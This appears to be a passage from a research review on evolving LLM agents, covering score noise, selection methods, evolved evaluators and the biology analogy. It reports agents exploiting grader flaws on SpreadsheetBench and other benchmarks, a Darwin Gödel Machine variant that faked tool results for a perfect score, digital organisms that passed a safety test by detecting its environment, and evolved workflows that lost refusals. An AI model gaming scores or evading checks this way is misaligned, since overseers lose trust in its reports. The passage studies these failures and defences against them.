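To find out whether useful changes exist, Ren's team had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills from its experience of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. With a randomly chosen skill, the agent succeeded 49.2% of the time. With the best of the 100 skills for each task, it would have succeeded an estimated 61.8% of the time.

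Most of that gain comes from picking the highest of many scores. The researchers simulated 100 equally good skills, put them through the same calculation and got 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are their evidence that some skills really are better. Under a tighter assumption about how much skills can differ, the gap shrinks to 2.2 points and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming.

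The study also reports that the best single skill scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above average. This is much weaker evidence, because a score from 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 identical skills could beat the average by 8 to 10 points through luck.

The selectors were also tested on a second set of 100 skills, this time on 11 tasks. A rule that used the result of one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The selection rules from GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which used two attempts, picked it 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the record of an attempt picked it 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

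This was a hard test for any rule based on results. If two skills each get one attempt at one task and the rule breaks ties at random, a skill with a success rate 10 percentage points higher wins only 55% of the time. Actual evolution runs score each candidate on more tasks, so their results matter more.

Ren's team therefore retested every version that GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite had produced on Terminal-Bench. According to the scores recorded during evolution, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. With eight attempts per task instead of one, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The validation set had 18 tasks, so the original gains amounted to fewer than two tasks.

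Separate runs all started from the same agent, but by the final round their true quality differed by a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. Biologists expect this pattern from drift, which makes isolated populations with the same ancestor grow different without any of them becoming better adapted.

Some evolved agents improve by more than drift would explain. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 evolved agents eight times each. On 97 banking tasks, four of the eight agents gained between 5.2 and 6.6 points, at least about three times the standard error. Eleven of the 16 improved on average, but all 16 lost some tasks that their ancestor could solve at least occasionally. One agent gained 5.2 points overall but lost ten such tasks.

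### Where the largest gains came from

Some evolution methods report gains of 10 to 40 points, far more than noise can explain. Ren's team examined these gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. They read the evolved prompts and skills, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that rule to the original agent. In the 27 model-benchmark pairs where the reported gain exceeded 3 points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of that gain.

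On eight of the benchmarks, the rule or the evolved text exploited an *evaluation shortcut*, behaviour that raises the score without improving the ability the test should measure. On SpreadsheetBench, the released grader read every formula as an empty cell, so an agent could gain about 30 points by writing plain numbers. On AIME 2025, the grader accepted only bare integers. On LiveMathematicianBench, some questions included the option that a stronger result than those in the other options could be proven, and this option was correct all 85 times it appeared.

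The researchers then repaired the graders and scored the same agents again. The median gain for GPT-5.4 nano on five of the benchmarks fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Evolved agent | Original agent plus one rule | Original agent, repaired test | Evolved agent, repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 58.0% | 64.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
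| DocVQA | 61.0% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 29.0% | 56.1% | 28.3% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

LiveMathematicianBench shows that the wording of a shortcut can affect whether a model follows it. The model mostly ignored the shortcut when it was stated as a single rule. The evolved skill also gave a reason for the rule, made the option the default and repeated the instruction just before the final answer.

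SpreadsheetBench comes close to a controlled experiment on resolution, because the rule about plain numbers had a large effect under the released grader and a small one under the repaired grader. All eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano discovered the rule under the released grader. It still helped under the repaired grader, because the repair relied on software that could not evaluate some formulas, but it added only about 6 points, or two to three tasks in a validation set of 39. Only 2 of 12 agents evolved under that grader kept the behaviour.

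A large gain can be a real improvement. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and GEPA's prompts kept 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because they made the agent better at finding those articles. On ALFWorld, where the researchers found no shortcut, two scaffold methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and correcting that setting alone gained 29 points in one run. Evolution can find both shortcuts and real improvements of this size because, in each case, one change helps on most tasks at once.

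The researchers chose each rule after reading the evolved text, so the one-rule test shows that one rule was enough to produce a gain, but not that the rest of the text was useless. Testing on held-out tasks would not have exposed these shortcuts. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that a shortcut that works across a whole benchmark also works on the benchmark's held-out tasks.

### What the study leaves open

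All seven methods leave the model's weights frozen. The tests of individual candidates used only Terminal-Bench and one model, and the retests of whole runs covered two methods and two models. None of the seven is an archive system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which started from a weak agent with more room for large improvements.

The study also did not test evolution on programs with deterministic scores. A program that packs circles into a square gets the same score every time, so σ is zero and a search can safely keep even an improvement in the fifth decimal place. Ren's team notes that evolution has accumulated steady gains on such problems. An agent that calls a language model doesn't have this advantage unless its designer finds a less noisy way to score it.

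### Repeated tests and stricter acceptance

The simplest remedy is to test each candidate more often. Ren's team repeated SkillOpt-Lite with 16 validation attempts per task instead of one, over 16 evolution runs. The average final score on the test tasks rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With one attempt, an ordinary candidate could score 80% by luck, after which no other candidate could replace it and the search stalled within four rounds. This supports the hypothesis directly, since only the testing changed, but validation took 16 times as many attempts. Staged evaluation needs fewer because it gives extra tests only to promising variants, but it can still drop a good variant that scores poorly by chance in its first tests.

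Testing both agents on the same tasks also helps. Fu and colleagues observed that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which draws tasks at random, can overrate an agent that happens to draw easy ones. If two agents each solve 40% of 60 tasks but disagree on only 12 of them, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 if each agent is tested on a separate set of 60 tasks.

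*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) builds an acceptance rule on this kind of comparison. The usual rule accepts any change that raises the score. Applying it hundreds of times to the same small test is like trying many hypotheses on one dataset and publishing whatever looks significant. PACE requires stronger evidence, in the form of a bet, before it accepts a change.

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run the current agent and the changed one on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the result.
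3. If only the changed agent succeeds, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the current agent succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss along the way, the change needs ten wins. If the change makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely and the average stake stays at 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the system checks.

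ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) whose prompts evolved on school mathematics and science questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. With the two larger models, the usual rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no substantial improvement was available, but the usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring clear evidence rather than from the betting scheme.

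However, PACE rejects small improvements. The test set had 40 questions, and a change had to win at least eight of them, a gain of 20 points, before PACE could accept it. A larger test set would not fully solve this. At the bet size used, the stake tends to shrink unless the changed agent wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, which many modest improvements would not do. Smaller bets would let PACE accept more of these improvements but would require more tasks. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless changes could still accept about five.

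Like strict regression control, PACE can discard stepping stones. Wang and colleagues found that stricter admission rules can discard useful alternatives, and that the highest-scoring agent did not produce the best descendants on average in any of the four groups they examined.

### Finer checks of behaviour

A pass-or-fail result at the end of a long task leaves out most of what happened during it. Ren's team also measured behaviour along the way, such as the share of an agent's checking commands that left error messages visible. This measure varied much less between repeated tests than the final result did, with a variance 13 to 57 times lower. Another measure showed that one scaffold method made GPT-5.6 Luna 18 percentage points less likely to run a check after editing a file, a change that the success rate did not show.

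Low noise alone does not make a measure useful for selection. A test that every agent passes would have no noise, but it would not separate good agents from bad ones. An agent could also run more checks without solving more tasks. Ren's team recommends these measures for diagnosis, and nobody has yet shown that selecting on them produces better agents.

### Why language model judges succeed in one study and fail in another

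A language model can compare two variants without running either, and in SIFT this worked well. Across 50 agents evolved on Polyglot, the rank correlation between the judge's ordering and the agents' scores was 0.68, which corresponds to ordering about three pairs in four correctly. On Terminal-Bench the correlation was about 0.7 with either of two judges. The judges in *The Resolution Hypothesis* did no better than chance, but that experiment differed from SIFT's in almost every respect.

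| | SIFT | *The Resolution Hypothesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Whole agents with different code | The same agent with different short skills |
| What the judge read | The full source code of both agents | The skill and the record of one attempt |
| Judge | Stronger than the model that solved the tasks | The same model that solved the tasks |
| Judgments per variant | Up to ten against leading agents, then combined | One score or about two pairings per task |
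| What the judge had to predict | Score over many tasks | Success rate on one task |

The kind of variant probably matters most. A careful reader can notice faults in source code, but would find no such clues in two pages of sensible advice about software engineering. The SIFT agent that solved 19 of 50 tasks had gained a tool for checking its own answers, but the tool was switched off by default. It also had a command-line tool that was described as keeping its state between calls but started afresh each time. The judge identified both problems and ranked another agent first. That agent had solved one fewer task in the search but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 28.1% for the top scorer.

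SIFT's judge also did worse with less information. When it saw only the list of changes, without the complete files, the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Judges are also less accurate when the variants are close in quality. The weaker of SIFT's two judges ordered only half the pairs correctly among the five agents it ranked highest on Terminal-Bench, while the stronger one ordered them all correctly. Five agents make only ten pairs, but the weaker judge's result matches the failure among the skills, whose true differences were small.

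These differences are enough to explain the conflict, but no experiment has given the same judge both kinds of variant, and SIFT's Terminal-Bench results come from one search per judge. For now, a judge seems useful for rejecting agents with visible faults and less useful for choosing between two sound ones.

### Evolution without benchmark scores

ELITE avoids noisy scores by merging compatible changes to one parent and checking only that the result runs. Ren and colleagues, a separate group, developed the method and tested the final agents on two benchmarks not used during evolution.

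| Method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro (used by the scoring methods) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, but keeping the best-scoring change | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE, but keeping the change preferred by a SIFT-style judge | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |

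The two Gödel machines improved by more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them but barely improved on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues warn that adaptation to the test can look like general progress when the same tasks guide a search and measure its result. ELITE's gains transferred better to other tasks. The evolved rows for the three main methods are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 3.1 points or less, so ELITE's lead on SWE-bench Verified is unlikely to be luck. The last two rows come from one run each.

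Other evidence is less favourable to ELITE. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, it scored lower than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0%), although it again did better on the other two benchmarks. Benchmark-guided search can also produce gains that transfer. In 2025, an agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench doubled its score on Polyglot.

ELITE may also have had an easy problem. When the researchers later scored seven changes from one early generation, six had raised the agent's score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the seventh had reduced it to 3.3%. A method could therefore improve the agent by keeping any change except the seventh. Later gains were smaller and less regular. The agent's score rose to 86.7% over the full run, but two of the five accepted updates made it worse, and ELITE had no scores it could have used to detect this.

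## When the score rewards the wrong thing

Repeated tests reduce the noise in a score, but they can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. With less noise, selection favours the wrong variants more reliably. Three failures can cause this problem, and each needs its own check.

- *Overfitting to the test items.* The variant suits the particular tasks used in the search. A prompt for the toy bug-fixing agent might say to look at the date functions first, because several of the 20 practice bugs are there. New tasks expose this failure, as when Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on private tests.
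- *Exploiting the scoring rule.* The variant uses an evaluation shortcut, such as deleting a failing test. New tasks don't expose this if they have the same kind of scoring. Someone has to repair the scoring, as Ren's team did when it examined large reported gains, or read what the agent actually did.
- *Losing an unmeasured trait.* The first prompt might tell the agent to ask before it deletes files, and a rewrite might drop that line. The score can remain an accurate measure of bug fixing throughout, so only a separate test of the trait exposes the loss.

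An unmeasured trait can disappear even if nothing selects against it. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping the instruction to ask before deleting files, and nothing restores it, the instruction has a 36% chance of surviving 50 generations. It will probably disappear sooner if it lowers the agent's score, for example because the agent runs out of time while waiting for an answer.

### More search finds more shortcuts

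Suppose a variant's score is its ability, which ranges evenly from 40 to 60 points, plus 25 points if it uses a shortcut. Two percent of new variants use the shortcut, whatever their ability. Even the weakest of these scores 65, so it beats every variant without the shortcut. The search therefore picks a variant that uses the shortcut whenever at least one appears, and the chance of that among *n* variants is 1 − 0.98*ⁿ*.

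| Variants tested | Chance that the winner uses the shortcut | Winner's average score | Winner's average ability | Winner's average ability if no shortcut existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 61.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 70.4 | 54.5 | 59.6 |
| 100 | 87% | 75.7 | 54.0 | 59.8 |
| 200 | 98% | 80.0 | 55.5 | 59.9 |

Increasing the number of variants from 10 to 100 raises the winner's score by 14 points and lowers its ability by almost 3. With 100 variants, the winner is usually the better of about two shortcut-takers, so the search has hardly selected for ability. With 200 variants, the search can choose among about four shortcut-takers, and the winner's ability begins to recover.

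The winner's children inherit the shortcut, so every variant may soon have it. If the bonus is fixed, it then no longer affects the ranking, and selection acts on ability again, although every score is 25 points too high. But if a rewrite can increase the bonus, selection will keep strengthening the shortcut. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, extra search only brings an agent to the wrong target sooner.

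### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers ran into these problems long before they evolved language model agents. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected many examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly, and some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which the simulation counted as speed. GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests only checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list.

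In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed. After Ofria made those inputs match the normal ones, organisms evolved that replicated faster only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

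In a more recent case, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve agents that no longer invented the results of tools they had never run. One variant got a perfect score without solving the problem. The system's archive recorded every variant's parent and code changes, so the researchers could trace the false success to a single modification and read it. The variant with the second-highest score, 1.67 out of 2, had made real progress.

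Sakana AI helped develop the system, and its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits the problem's quick discovery to this record. Someone still has to read the record, though, which is practical for a run of 150 iterations but much less so for one that produces thousands of variants.

### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended, harmful results. The researchers tested changes to an agent's workflow, memory, tools and weights. Only the workflow test involved a search among variants, so most of their evidence concerns learning within one agent.

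For that test, the researchers used AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code. They ran it for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, then tested the best workflow on requests for harmful code from another benchmark, RedCode-Gen. The table includes this result and two from the memory tests.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a corrective instruction |
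|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow selected on programming problems | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Notes from coding tasks | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of which actions had earned good feedback | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The evolved workflow made three independent attempts at each request, then chose one in a final step that tended to prefer more detailed programs. In one case it chose working code for communicating with an attacker's server over a version that only printed messages. Preferring complete programs helps on ordinary programming problems, and nothing in the search penalized its effect on harmful requests. However, the test compared only the first workflow with the last. A person could have designed the same workflow, probably with the same result, so the drop in refusals isn't clearly due to evolutionary selection.

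The second row comes from an agent that wrote down strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. Its refusal rate fell by 45 points, although SWE-bench tasks don't involve harmful requests. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on their notes without thinking about the new situation. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, recovered 12.5 of the 45 points.

In the third test, good feedback was a proxy for the real goal. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In one case, the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had received good feedback before. The researchers deliberately made the histories misleading, so the 71.8% figure measures how agents respond to misleading memories, not how often they form them.

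In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

The results on tools are harder to interpret. In one test, agents built a tool for a harmless task and then reused it in a riskier one. Across eight models with 25 cases each, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. When agents had to decide whether to adopt outside software with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Its refusal rate rose to 69% when it was told to check for safety first. These are serious weaknesses, but they don't show that the agents had become less safe, because there was no earlier version to compare them with.

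Training models on their own output lowered safety scores for every model tested. Further safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Held-out tasks and protected scoring code

Held-out tasks are the usual remedy for overfitting. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), one system rewrote its whole scaffold at once. Its winner on the search tasks scored 35.0 on a combined measure of function and security, below the original agent's 43.3. Variants that changed separate parts of the scaffold improved to 58.3. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) uses its held-out tasks only for the final evaluation. If a designer repeatedly adjusts the search based on the held-out score, those tasks become part of the search.

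Another remedy is to put the scoring code where the agent can't change it. *Evo-Bench* (2026) lets a language model inspect failures, scores and even expected answers, but write only to its own workspace and the scaffold it is improving. The model could still copy answers into the scaffold, so Evo-Bench checks whether protected information reaches the agent while it works. Some tasks require searching the web, so Evo-Bench also scans web results for known benchmark answers rather than turning off access.

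*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) applies the same idea to safety restrictions. An agent that can edit its scaffold can also remove any restrictions written there, so the system keeps all its safeguards outside the scaffold. The paper also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

But a protected scoring rule can still be wrong. As *Veritas* (2026) points out, a search will exploit a flaw in the scorer, and benchmark scorers have flaws even after expensive expert review. The plain numbers earned 30 points on SpreadsheetBench without any tampering with the grader. A score also depends only on the evidence an agent leaves behind, so an agent that controls that evidence can influence the result without changing the scorer's code.

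Hiding the scoring code may help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that variants in the tool experiment cheated more often when they could see the checking functions. But the variant with the false perfect score appeared in a run where the functions were hidden.

### Selecting for safety as well as ability

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a self-improving system could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations. They also argue that the same process could produce safer agents if the score included safety. Robeyns and colleagues similarly suggest adding safety tests that each version must pass before it can write the next one.

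*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) selects for both safety and capability. It evolves scaffolds in which several copies of a language model work together, starting from seven designs written by people. It groups scaffolds with similar code and picks parents from each group by a Pareto rule similar to GEPA's, but based on safety and capability instead of scores on individual tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then modifies or combines the parents to make ten new scaffolds per generation.

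A language model scored safety by judging answers to harmful prompts that had been strengthened with known attacks. The researchers ran the system for 20 generations on each of three capability tests. They also measured helpfulness on questions from TruthfulQA but did not use it for selection. The best original scaffolds scored 40.8% on safety and 87.2% on helpfulness.

| Evolved scaffold | Capability | Best original scaffold's capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
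|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the reading run | 62.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Chosen from the general knowledge run | 84.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Chosen from the science run | 36.8% | 32.4% | 49.2% | 86.8% |
| Safest from the science run | 31.2% | 32.4% | 95.2% | 49.6% |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, based on relative gains of 111%, 107% and 21% over the best original scaffold. By this measure, selection made scaffolds much safer in two of the three runs. Rosser and Foerster also say that capability stayed the same or improved, but the scaffold from the reading run, one of those two, did worse than six of the seven originals.

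The scaffold in the last row reached 95.2% on safety largely by refusing to answer, even when the question was harmless. Rosser and Foerster excluded such scaffolds from their final choice, which is why the gain in the science run was only 21%. The parent rule can't remove a scaffold with the highest safety score, because no other scaffold can beat it on both measures.

One solution is to set a minimum level of usefulness first. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compares scaffolds on safety only if they complete enough of their tasks. It then evolves attacks to find weaknesses in the scaffolds that look safe, so that they are tested against more than the attacks its designers thought of.

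The method does not inherently favour safety. Rosser and Foerster also ran AgentBreeder with the safety score reversed, and it produced capable scaffolds that were easier to attack. They did this to find weaknesses, but the result also shows what could happen if a designer rewarded unsafe behaviour by mistake.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

No program can score some kinds of work, such as writing a research paper. A language model can act as the judge, but the search may end up exploiting a judge that never changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and lets the judges evolve too. Each variant contains an agent that does the task, an evaluator that judges such work, and a meta agent that can edit both.

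1. The system freezes one evaluator for a period called an *epoch*. That evaluator grades every task agent, so all the grades come from the same judge.
2. Meanwhile, the system tests the evaluators in other variants on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, these are real papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best evaluator on the anchor takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
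4. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases the grades that the old one gave and regrades old variants only when the search returns to them.

The anchor comparison scores each evaluator by the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution, the same kind that the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws from. This favours evaluators with more evidence. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 64%, and one that is right on 75 of 100 scores about 67%, so the second would win.

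The anchor ties the evaluators to the intended goal. An evaluator can't get promoted by grading agents in its own lineage generously, because those grades don't count in the comparison. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimated score is within η of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the evaluator it replaces.

Some runs add a test to correct evaluators that are too lenient with machine-written work. When a new evaluator takes over, the system collects the work that the old one accepted and gives later candidate evaluators credit for rejecting it. This credit makes up a quarter of their score, and the rest comes from the anchor.

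The main comparison is with a similar search whose evaluators stay fixed. The final tests used tasks that neither search had seen.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | 21 of 28 solved | 23 of 28 solved |
| Polyglot | 116 of 166 solved | 119 of 166 solved |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The leads in coding are only two and three tasks, so they could be luck. The evolved reviewers are also unlikely to explain the lead on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed their tests, and the best coding agent appeared before the last reviewer took over. Most of the code changes in that run affected parts shared by the coder and the reviewer, and these changes may have helped the coder more than the reviews did.

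The evidence from paper writing is stronger. One of the four reviewers came from the same run as the evolved writer, but the acceptance rates are still 25.7% and 42.0% without it. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, a reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although the conference had accepted only half of the human papers in the sample. That reviewer was right on 78% of the anchor papers, compared with about 95% for the full system's reviewer, though the second figure is uncertain by 10 points.

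However, no human experts judged the evolved papers, and the strictest of the four reviewers accepted only 1% and 2% of them. For mathematical proofs, evolving the evaluators improved results only after the search had used about four times as many tokens as the search with fixed evaluators. The average grade then rose from 3.73 to 4.33 out of 7. A prover designed by people scored 4.07, but it scored marginally higher than the evolved prover when the researchers excluded the grader that had evolved with the new prover.

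Iacob and colleagues also report that rewarding the reviewer for rejecting previously accepted papers corrected a bias. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer accepted about 30% of each, but its accuracy on human papers was 80% instead of 88%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody established. If the machine-written papers were worse, the new reviewer was still too lenient with them.

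The anchor also limits how good the evaluators can become. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a biased anchor can mislead them, and that even an accurate one limits them to its standards. Because the search keeps choosing whichever evaluator scores highest on the anchor, an evaluator could overfit to the anchor's 100 validation papers, or learn to predict conference decisions from features that have little to do with a paper's quality.

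## Where the comparison with biology fails

Agents in an archive vary, inherit from their parents and leave different numbers of descendants, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, and the Price equation applies to them as it does to organisms. But very different populations meet these conditions. Godfrey-Smith later distinguished paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones, and *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) uses this framework to compare AI with living things. In a paradigm case, copying is accurate, most variations are small, and similar individuals have similar fitness. Searches over agents differ from this pattern in ways that affect how the searches should be designed.

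### Mutation

Animal and plant cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion base pairs each time they copy their DNA. At that rate, a search that made 100 variants per generation would take about 100 million generations to produce one particular change. An agent search also has to generate and test variants, but it avoids this delay because a language model proposes changes for a reason rather than at random.

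Natural variation also has some structure, because a random change to DNA can have an orderly effect on the body. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) describes regulatory genes that switch whole developmental programs on and off. Altering one such pathway in fruit flies produced fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings.

A larger difference is that random mutation keeps pushing descendants away from a good design. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the long-run growth rate of a population around a fitness peak of height *f*:

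λ = *f* × (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(*d*/2)

Here *d* is the number of traits, and ν is large when mutations are big compared with the width of the peak. With two traits, a narrow peak of height 1 and ν = 1 gives a growth rate of 0.38. A plateau half as high with ν = 0.01 gives 0.45, so the population on the plateau outcompetes the one on the peak. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". A language model that can identify the fragile parts of an agent may avoid changing them, so a narrow peak could be less of a disadvantage.

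Large random mutations are usually harmful in biology, but in the EvoTrace runs, architectural edits were more likely than other edits to raise a program's score. A designer who took the biology literally and limited every change to a few lines might miss some of these improvements.

### Fitness

In nature, fitness usually means how many offspring an organism leaves. In an agent search, the designer chooses a score, and a separate rule uses it to select which variants produce children. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, for example, also favours variants with few children so far.

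The correspondence between a surviving species and a surviving agent lineage is the most misleading one, because it makes survival look like proof of quality. Lasting 50 generations shows only that an agent lineage does well under the scoring rule, whereas a species that has lasted a million years has shown that it can live in its surroundings. Designers who overlook this difference may release the winner without an independent test because it has outlasted hundreds of rivals. In Lo and Zhao's model, only selection on real outcomes corrected a wrong target.

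### Extinction

An archived agent can become a parent long after better ones have appeared, whereas an extinct species such as the dodo can no longer reproduce. The nearest equivalent in an organism is a set of genes that evolution has switched off but not destroyed. Erden notes that such genes may allow an ancestral trait to return.

Harris's model shows why keeping old designs matters. It represents self-designing AI as an endlessly branching tree in which programs never return to an earlier design. Fitness can then fall without limit, for example if each program designs a single, slightly worse successor. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. An archive offers similar protection by keeping the original programs.

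Extinction is permanent in nature, but an evolutionary algorithm can store a losing variant and return to it later. Overlooking this difference leads to two opposite mistakes. A designer may delete the losers after each round, and so lose variants that take little storage and could have led to later improvements. Or a designer may keep testing weak variants to preserve their traits, although a stored variant needs no more tests until someone wants to build on it.

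### Population size

The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new variants in a run, whereas natural populations can number in the billions. Size affects how small an advantage selection can preserve. If a new variant leaves a fraction *s* more offspring than its rivals in a population of *N*, a standard approximation gives its chance of eventually taking over as

(1 − e^(−2*s*))/(1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

A single new variant with a 1% advantage has a 3.1% chance of eventually taking over a population of 50, compared with 2% for a variant with no advantage. In a population of a million, the variant with the advantage has a 2% chance, compared with one in a million for the variant without it. Large populations can therefore build complex organs from advantages that would mostly vanish in a small population.

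Drift affects populations of agents too, so gentle selection among a few dozen similar agents can't be relied on to accumulate tiny gains. Designers can compensate by making selection stronger, for example by always keeping the highest-scoring variant. However, stronger selection doesn't make the scores more accurate, so it can also preserve a variant that scored well by luck.

### Individuals and generations

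In many searches, every variant calls the same frozen language model, so it is unclear whether the individual is the scaffold, the scaffold and model together, or one running copy. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's observation that a single AI system may start dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. For choosing parents, it makes sense to treat the scaffold as the individual, because it is what the search copies and changes.

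The shared model matters more for judging reliability. Suppose five agents review a piece of code and each has a 20% chance of missing a bug. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time. If the error comes from a blind spot in their shared model, all five miss it together 20% of the time. A designer who counts variants as independent individuals would therefore trust their agreement too much.

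Replacing the shared model also changes every agent at once, which has no real equivalent in biology. The effect can differ between agents. A newer Claude model, for example, improved the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent but not its first one. A designer who kept the old scores after such a change would be choosing parents by how the agents performed with the old model.

The term "generation" applies just as loosely. An archive-based algorithm can select a parent from any point in the run, so its eightieth iteration may produce a grandchild of the first agent. Lineages can also mix, as they do in Group-Evolving Agents. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less when improvements spread freely between lineages. Such spreading also happens to some extent in biology. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares it with the way bacteria acquire genes for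 antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria.

### The environment

Much of an organism's environment consists of other evolving organisms, and the same can be true of software. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites that exploited other parasites.

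SWE-bench's tasks don't change as the agents evolve. Once the agents have solved the tasks within their reach, little remains to reward except luck and evaluation shortcuts. Designers who expect a fixed benchmark to produce endless novelty, as life on Earth has, would therefore waste much of their budget. They can add harder tasks or let the evaluators evolve too, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but a fixed test keeps scores from different times comparable.

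### Hendrycks's argument

These differences also bear on a dispute about AI in general. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues in four steps that evolution is likely to make the most influential AIs selfish. "Selfish" here means behaving in ways that spread one's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the motive. For example, when a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother will mate again sooner.

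1. AIs will differ, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between militaries will weaken human control, so success in spreading will shape AIs more than their designers' intentions do.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the conditions that allow altruism to evolve probably won't hold between advanced AIs and people.
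4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

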